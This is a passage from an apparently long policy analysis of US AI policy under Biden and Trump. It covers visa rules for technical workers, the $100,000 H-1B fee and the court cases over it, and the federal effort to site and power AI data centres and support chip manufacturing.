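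The text does not support that reading. The clause in the White House memorandum covers "all visa applicants working with sensitive technologies", including applicants for temporary visas, and would streamline the security review at the consulate. Some green-card applicants go through that review too, but labour certification happens earlier and belongs to the Labor Department, which was not among the memorandum's 26 addressees. Jacobs's criticism fits Executive Order 14110 better, because in that order Biden had told the Labor Department to ask the public about updating Schedule A.

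Jacobs' economic argument, that employers short of workers would be raising pay, does not depend on the misreading. According to the Center's analysis of census data, wages in most science and technology occupations fell between 2017 and 2022, and those in tech occupations rose by only 0.3 per cent a year. Many Americans with relevant degrees were working in other fields, and Jacobs inferred that employers could attract them with better offers. The Council of Economic Advisers partly agreed, listing incentives for capable workers to move into AI as one of three ways to increase supply.

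The evidence for AI specialists is different. The Council cited a survey in which AI professionals' salaries rose by 10 to 13 per cent between 2021 and 2022, but consumer prices rose by about 8 per cent in 2022, so inflation may account for most of that. Job postings are clearer evidence. Postings for AI software skills grew by 31.7 per cent a year from 2015 to 2022, while relevant doctorates grew by 2.9 per cent. On Jacobs' own test, there is a case for a shortage in AI, but the case is weak for science and technology as a whole. A policy confined to AI specialists would therefore be easier to defend than one for every technical occupation. The memorandum left "sensitive technologies" undefined, and the term could cover many of those occupations.

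Kraus accepted that the government may have to choose between a larger AI industry and one in which Americans hold more of the jobs.

### Espionage and the transfer of technology

Biden also made the case for caution in the memorandum, where Section 3.2 lists research collaborations and insider threats among the methods foreign states have used to obtain American science. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, had warned in its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) that foreign efforts to acquire American know-how were growing while the American advantage narrowed. The commission also wanted protection that did not stifle innovation.

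State Department officials told GAO that Mantis checks are useful despite the low refusal rate, because agencies can use the information in the file to guard against illegal transfers even after the department issues a visa. Screening may also deter some people from applying. A check before entry takes little effort compared with an investigation after someone has had access to a company's code.

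Kraus replied that only a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets, but gave no estimate of that fraction. Kraus also argued that companies could vet staff and tighten their computer security, and that China had less to gain by copying because it was already close behind. This last argument is weaker if unreleased models make the American lead wider than it looks. CSET's *Restrictive Immigration Policies Threaten U.S. AI Sector* went further, concluding that visa screening against technology transfer was "causing serious harm" and needed a thorough review.

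Much of the transfer is legal, and visa checks are unlikely to prevent it. The Council found that many of the researchers who moved to China for work had earned a first degree there and then a doctorate in the United States. Those who fear espionage can cite this as a reason to admit fewer Chinese students, while supporters of admission can argue that the United States should help graduates stay so that they do not take their training to China.

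### What Biden's agencies did

Agencies had begun most of the known visa measures under Executive Order 14110, a year before the memorandum. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking American Competitiveness*, Biden asked for students and visiting scholars to be able to renew their visas without leaving the country. He also asked the Department of Homeland Security to update the H-1B rules and clarify the criteria for O-1 visas and for green cards based on exceptional ability. He asked the State Department to revise the skills list, which requires some exchange visitors to spend two years at home before they can apply for certain other visas.

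The State Department revised the skills list in December 2024 and dropped China and India from it, which freed many visiting researchers from the two-year rule. The Department of Homeland Security issued its H-1B rule the same month. The Labor Department asked for comments on Schedule A but had added no science or technology occupations to it by the time Biden left office.

The Federation also suggested bolder uses of executive power, such as admitting leading AI researchers under parole (discretionary permission to enter without a visa) or reissuing green cards that earlier administrations had failed to use. The government had previously recovered more than 140,000 visas for applicants from the Western Hemisphere. There is no sign that agencies took such steps between the memorandum and the inauguration.

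No result of the 90-day visa review appears to be public. The national security adviser may have convened the agencies before Biden left office, or the new administration may have let the deadline pass. Because the triggers are secret, agencies could have changed them without outsiders noticing.

### Visa policy under Trump

The published changes after January 2025 made security reviews more common. Holland & Hart's *Navigating Administrative Processing and Heightened Visa Vetting Procedures* (2025), a law firm's summary of the first three months, reported more administrative processing and wider checks of applicants' social media. In May 2025 the State Department paused student visa processing while it prepared new vetting rules for students and exchange visitors. It announced no extra staff, according to the National Law Review's *Department of State Announces New Screening and Vetting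 Requirements*. The new policy was the opposite of Biden's visa clause on both staffing and what triggers a security review.

Trump's largest single change was Proclamation 10973, signed on 19 September 2025, which required employers to pay $100,000 for a new H-1B worker who was outside the United States, unless officials found that the worker served the national interest. It did not apply to workers already in the country who were changing status, moving to a new employer or extending a stay. An AI company could therefore still hire a foreign graduate of an American university without paying the fee, but usually had to pay it for a researcher living in Beijing or Paris. The fee is large for a start-up hiring a junior researcher, though small compared with what a famous researcher is paid.

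Twenty states sued over the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, and in June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for them, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). An appeals court restored the fee on 12 June while it considered the government's request for a longer stay, then refused that request on 24 July, according to Klasko's *Appeals Court Keeps $100,000 H-1B Fee Blocked* (2026). The appeals judges thought the immigration statute did not clearly authorise such a charge (Barnes & Thornburg, *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision*). In a separate case, another court found the fee lawful, and an appeal is pending in Washington (Littler, *Appellate Court Pauses $100,000 H-1B Fee Policy*). Trump nevertheless extended the proclamation that imposed the fee on 18 September 2026 (White House, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant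 Workers*, 2026).

Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 21 September 2027 and sets out the results the administration claimed:

- Officials approved more than 700 petitions after payment of the fee.
- New H-1B visa applications at consulates fell by 97 per cent between fiscal years 2025 and 2027. The second of those years had not begun when officials released the figure, so it presumably refers to that year's quota.
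- Lottery registrations from large IT outsourcing companies fell from 24,946 to 2,055.
- The share of registrations for people with advanced degrees from American universities rose from 45.1 to 66.1 per cent.

The last two figures support the administration's claim that the programme had shifted towards more skilled workers, but they may only mean that outsourcing companies left and employers hired people already in the country instead. American graduates have seen little benefit so far. From September 2025 to June 2026, unemployment among recent graduates fell from 5.8 to 5.7 per cent, while underemployment rose from 41.8 to 42.0 per cent. Nine months is a short period and H-1B workers are a small part of the labour market, but these figures do not support the view that fewer foreign hires would quickly open up jobs.

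Immigration officials have since proposed a second fee of $103,265 on every petition under the H-1B cap. Unlike the first, it would cover people already in the United States, including the foreign doctoral graduates AI companies recruit on American campuses. Most petitions from universities would be exempt.

The administration also changed the H-1B lottery, giving better odds to applicants in a higher wage tier for their occupation. Kraus thought the proposal would favour seniority over scarce skill, since a well-paid event planner could outrank an early-career AI engineer. The Institute for Progress estimated that the change would raise the median H-1B salary by only 3 per cent. The Gold Card, as planned in late 2025, offered faster approval of a green card for $1 million plus a $15,000 processing fee. Indian and Chinese buyers might still have had to wait years because of per-country limits.

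None of this seems to have been aimed at AI specialists. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that nobody on the AI team would work on immigration. Public opinion did not force the administration to act either. In a 2024 Pew Research Center poll, 71 per cent of Trump's supporters favoured admitting more highly skilled immigrants.

Evidence of the effect on AI researchers is mostly indirect. In 2025 the administration proposed limiting student stays to four years, less than most doctorates take. In one survey, 18 per cent of international students who planned to complete a doctorate and stay said they would definitely not have come if such a rule had been in place, and another 31 per cent said they probably would not have. People often do not act on such answers, and early government data for 2025 showed a smaller fall in student numbers than some observers had expected.

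The H-1B figures do not separate AI engineers from other workers, such as event planners, and no published series shows how many AI specialists applied, waited, gave up or went elsewhere. Biden's Executive Order 14110 had directed agencies to publish data on how experts in AI and other critical technologies used the immigration system. After Trump revoked the order, no such requirement remained in force.

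## Chips, data centres and power: what was built and on whose terms

A company building a large data centre in the United States needs a grid connection from a utility and zoning approval from local officials, neither of which the president can grant. Biden's computing orders therefore depended more on people outside the federal government than his visa orders did.

### Why power holds up construction

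The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) sets out the problem in detail. The National Economic Council wrote it in response to clause 3.1(c)(iii) of the memorandum. It appeared on 14 January 2025, more than three months before the deadline. Biden had suggested it might cover chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power and the electricity it needs, and companies large enough to build frontier models. The Council confined it to power and permitting, with only a paragraph on chip factories and little on capital. The *AI Talent Report*, published the same day, covered the workers.

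Data centres used about 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023, and the Energy Department expected them to use between 7 and 12 per cent by 2028. Forecasts for 2030 vary more widely. Wells Fargo expected AI's consumption to rise from 8 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 652 in 2030. The Electric Power Research Institute expected all American data centres to reach 9 per cent of national demand, which is roughly 400 terawatt-hours at today's consumption. The Council attributed the differences between forecasts partly to companies keeping their training plans secret.

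New power plants take a long time to connect to the grid. The owner requests a connection, the grid operator studies whether the lines can carry the extra power, and someone has to pay for any upgrades. The typical time from request to operation rose from under two years for projects built between 2000 and 2007 to a median of five years for those built in 2023. More than 2,500 gigawatts of generation and storage was then waiting to connect. Data-centre companies, meanwhile, were asking utilities for 300 to 1,000 megawatts or more within one to three years.

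Permits add to the delay. A new transmission line takes about four years on average, and so does a full federal environmental review. A permit to build near federally protected wetlands takes 18 months to two years. Companies can usually seek these approvals at the same time, so the periods can overlap. In 2023 Congress limited full environmental reviews to two years, so the four-year average probably reflects the older rules.

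No federal law specifically regulates AI data centres. Federal review more often applies to the power lines that serve them, or to projects that use federal money or land. State and local land-use permits can also take years.

### From the task force to the research computers

The White House had started work on permits before Biden signed the memorandum. It met technology and utility executives on 12 September 2024 and then set up a Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure. The memorandum's permitting clause gave this work a formal basis six weeks later.

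According to the White House assessment, the Permitting Council, which coordinates federal reviews of large projects, set timetables for agencies. The Army Corps of Engineers told developers which of its existing general permits might speed up building. The Energy Department gave them information on closed coal plants, more than a hundred of which may still have usable grid connections. This was practical help, but the National Economic Council did not name a data centre that started construction sooner because of it.

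The Energy Department's pilot on federated AI was relevant to the power shortage because a developer who can split a training run between several sites needs a smaller grid connection at each. Some companies were already training large models this way. The drawback is that chips at different sites have to exchange results over long-distance links. It is unclear whether the department launched the pilot on time. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered security agencies to start sharing AI data and models with each other, but did not repeat the order to test training across separate sites.

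The National AI Research Resource has outlasted the memorandum. The National Science Foundation launched the pilot in January 2024, nine months before Biden directed the agency to continue it. In CSET's comments on the memorandum, Kyle Miller questioned whether the government would provide any new computing resources or expand the programme beyond a pilot.

Trump kept the programme. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends using the pilot to give researchers more access to private companies' computers and models, and creating a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run it. The House Science Committee (2026) still called it a pilot two years after its launch. The committee traced it to the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed at the end of Trump's first term, so the programme would probably have survived without Biden's memorandum.

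### Biden's terms for building on federal land

Biden's most ambitious attempt to speed up construction was Executive Order 14141, which he signed six days before leaving office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), cites NSM-25 several times. Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three sites each by 28 February 2025, if possible, and to choose developers by 30 June. Construction was to begin by 1 January 2026, and the data centres were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

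The developers would own the buildings and lease the land at market value. In return, they had to accept conditions, which the two departments would write into the leases as far as the law and the national interest allowed:

- Developers had to obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's consumption hour by hour.
- They had to pay all the costs, including environmental reviews, new transmission lines and eventual demolition.
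- They had to follow federal security standards, including for the protection of model weights, and work with the AI Safety Institute on testing models for national security risks.
- They had to plan to offer spare computing power to start-ups and small firms.

The hourly rule was stricter than annual matching, which lets a company buy enough solar power over a year to equal its total consumption and still rely on gas every night. Under Biden's rule, the company would have needed clean power at night too, from sources such as batteries, nuclear plants or geothermal wells. Gas plants qualified only if they captured at least 90 per cent of their carbon dioxide.

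These conditions were hard to meet by the 2027 target, given the five-year wait for a grid connection. Biden therefore favoured sites near planned power plants that had a connection agreement but no buyer, and had not started construction. This would have avoided much of the queue, but it would have added less clean power than it seemed to if some of those plants would soon have found another buyer.

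### Trump's terms

Trump revoked the order after 190 days, on 23 July 2025, by signing the White House's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). He kept the offer of federal land but dropped the clean-power rule, the rule that developers pay all costs, and the conditions on security and model testing. The new order covers equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power but does not mention solar or wind. It also directs the Commerce Department to launch a financial support initiative, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the aid does not trigger an environmental review.

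Trump adopted many of the permitting changes that Biden's National Economic Council had recommended six months earlier. Both wanted more exemptions from detailed environmental review for routine work, wider use of the Permitting Council's fast track, general permits for construction near wetlands, and the reuse of old industrial sites. Both also wanted private companies to do the building. They disagreed mainly about the source of the electricity and the obligations that should come with federal land.

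The search for sites continued through the change of policy. In April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, the Energy Department published a list of 16 possible locations. It chose four of them the day after Trump revoked the order, according to GAIN's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025). By October it had asked for proposals at three of the four, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). It asked for proposals at the fourth, Paducah, in November. A fifth site, Portsmouth, joined the programme in March 2026.

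| Site | Plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SoftBank to finance a campus, with OpenAI as the main tenant; gas plants of up to 9.2 gigawatts | Ohio regulators considering the first plant, of 1.7 gigawatts, in November |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield to build a 1.8-gigawatt campus; NextEra to add 2 gigawatts of gas power and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries | Developers chosen in July; power agreement subject to state approval; completion due in 2031 |
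| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1-gigawatt data centre with its own power supply | Amentum chosen in July to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Private data centres on two plots | Department turned down all proposals for the time being |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Data centre with power generation | Proposals requested in 2025; no sign of a chosen developer |

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives Brookfield's completion date, which is four years after Biden's target for full operation. Some of the campus may open earlier, and Biden's target was optimistic. But the later date suggests that removing the clean-power rule was not enough to make construction quick, because gas plants also need turbines, pipelines and state approval.

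The Ohio project is much larger. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI would take most of the space. In October, Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, promoted the project in Cincinnati, and *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* (Steffen, 2026) described it as possibly the world's largest data centre. *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) found that outside analysts saw more potential pitfalls than promise in its power supply.

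At Oak Ridge, the department promoted the land to companies in October 2025 and received proposals by December. Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported in August 2026 that the department was concentrating on the leases in Ohio and Kentucky instead. Two surrounding counties had adopted two-year moratoriums on data centres, but these did not apply to the city of Oak Ridge. The department's spokesman did not give local opposition as a reason for the change.

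### Chips: finding threats and paying for factories

Data centres also depend on a supply of advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 addressed this dependence by paying companies to build factories in the United States. The memorandum's supply-chain clause was meant instead to find the points where a foreign state could interrupt or tamper with supply. For example, a new factory in Arizona might still depend on a single foreign supplier for a chemical, a weakness that subsidising the factory would not reveal.

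It is unclear whether intelligence officials finished the list. Biden did not require them to publish it, and they would have had good reason to keep it secret, since an adversary could use it as a guide.

The White House assessment credits the CHIPS Act with putting the United States on course to make nearly 30 per cent of the world's leading-edge chips by 2032, up from none when Biden took office. All five leading-edge manufacturers of processors and DRAM memory were building or expanding there. The 30 per cent figure is the administration's forecast for its own programme and depends on companies finishing factories that were still under construction.

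Biden also tried to create customers for these factories. Under Executive Order 14141, AI developers on federal land would have had to buy an appropriate share of American-made chips where practicable, or plan to make such chips suitable for their systems. This requirement ended when the order was revoked.

Trump did not cancel the CHIPS programme outright, but he changed what the government received for its money. In August 2025 his administration converted about $8.9 billion in awards that Intel had not yet received into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. Taxpayers will gain if the shares rise, but the deal did not by itself pay for any additional factories, because the government had already awarded Intel the money.

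The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) announced a tariff in January but exempted chips imported to build up the American technology supply chain. The exemption keeps costs down for domestic projects but gives the companies running them less reason to buy American-made chips. Trump said he might later impose broader tariffs, with relief for companies that manufacture in the United States.

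### Clean power or any power

Biden's case for clean power was partly about climate change. He wanted a power sector free of carbon pollution by 2035, and a gas plant that opens in 2031 could run for decades after that. He also expected data centres to create a market for new technologies, such as advanced geothermal power, that American companies could then sell abroad.

The argument for using any available fuel is that delay is the greater danger. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, written in 2025 with support from OpenAI, estimated that new data centres would need 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030 and that the grid had essentially no spare capacity. It recommended that the government speed up the mix developers already preferred (gas, solar and batteries) and support nuclear power for the longer term. OpenAI has since agreed to become the main tenant of a gas-powered campus,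 which gives it a direct interest in this advice but does not make the estimates wrong.

Neither president fully followed that approach. Biden excluded gas without carbon capture from federal sites, while Trump left solar and wind off the list of equipment his order supports. Both left out some of the power sources that developers could build soonest, which is a drawback if speed is the priority.

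China's experience is also inconclusive. The National Economic Council noted that China had added a lot of clean power in 2023, which shows that a country can build it quickly. But most Chinese data centres still ran on coal, so supporters of American gas plants could argue that a data centre driven abroad by strict rules might use dirtier power.

### Household bills and local harm

A large data centre can raise other people's electricity bills because it competes with them for a limited supply of power and because the utility may spread the cost of new lines over all its customers. In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), Biden promised that the programme would not "impose any new costs on American families". His order supported this promise by requiring developers on federal land to pay for the lines and plants they needed.

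Trump's order had no such condition, but his administration later made a similar promise called the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The Department of Energy says the Paducah project will help lower bills because its generation and storage will exceed the campus's needs and the surplus will go to the regional grid. The gas plants would produce 2 gigawatts and the campus would need 1.8, which leaves only 0.2 gigawatts, enough for about 150,000 homes, when everything is running. Shutting down one large turbine for repairs could eliminate that surplus. The batteries would help at peak times, but they do not generate electricity.

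The CSIS report proposed a third way to pay, which was to spend $2.4 billion left in a federal grid programme on high-voltage lines that serve data centres. It also asked Congress to consider adding more. This would shift some of the cost from electricity customers to taxpayers, though many people are both. Biden's rule was the clearest of the three about who should pay, but no developer signed a lease under it.

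Some objections are about the effects on people who live nearby. The first gas plant at Portsmouth could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year and nearly 2,400 tons of pollutants, including those that form smog and soot, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026), published by an environmental campaign group. If the later plants emitted at the same rate, the full 9.2 gigawatts would produce about 49 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Just over half the people within three miles have low incomes, and the county has the ninth-highest cancer rate in Ohio.

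The cancer rate does not show that air pollution is the cause, and the site's history of uranium enrichment complicates the comparison. Biden had told officials to prefer places where the cancer risk from air pollution was no higher than the national average, a more precise test than the overall cancer rate. The proposed gas plant would also have failed his clean-power rule unless it captured nearly all of its carbon dioxide.

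Supporters can point to local jobs. The department expects a private investment of more than $100 billion at Paducah to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) adds that the department does not expect to finish cleaning up the old uranium plant until 2065, so the land has few obvious alternative uses. Still, 600 permanent jobs is a small number for an investment of that size.

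### Who can take credit for the American lead in compute

The United States had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing power in May 2025. The CSIS report used a different measure and found that American companies controlled more than half of the world's AI chips, though some of the chips they controlled may be in data centres abroad. Both figures are more than a year old, but the country almost certainly had a large lead at the time.

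The memorandum contributed very little to it. In May 2025 the memorandum was seven months old, and the Energy Department had not yet chosen its first four sites. On the day Biden signed it, Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, already listed "abundant compute power" among American strengths. Adjusted for inflation, private spending on data-centre construction had doubled in the two years before January 2025.

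Private investment explains much more of what was built. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) put private AI investment in the United States at more than $470 billion between 2013 and 2024, compared with about $50 billion in the European Union. Companies often chose private land for its access to the grid, as Meta did for a 2-gigawatt data centre in Louisiana.

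Federal policy still had some influence. Export controls probably increased the American share of computing power by limiting how many advanced chips China could buy, though they added none at home. Trade policy also brought in some of the private money. The Portsmouth project, the largest data centre planned on federal land, owes more to Trump's tariffs than to Biden's memorandum, because SoftBank agreed to finance it as part of a deal in which the United States lowered tariffs on Japanese goods.
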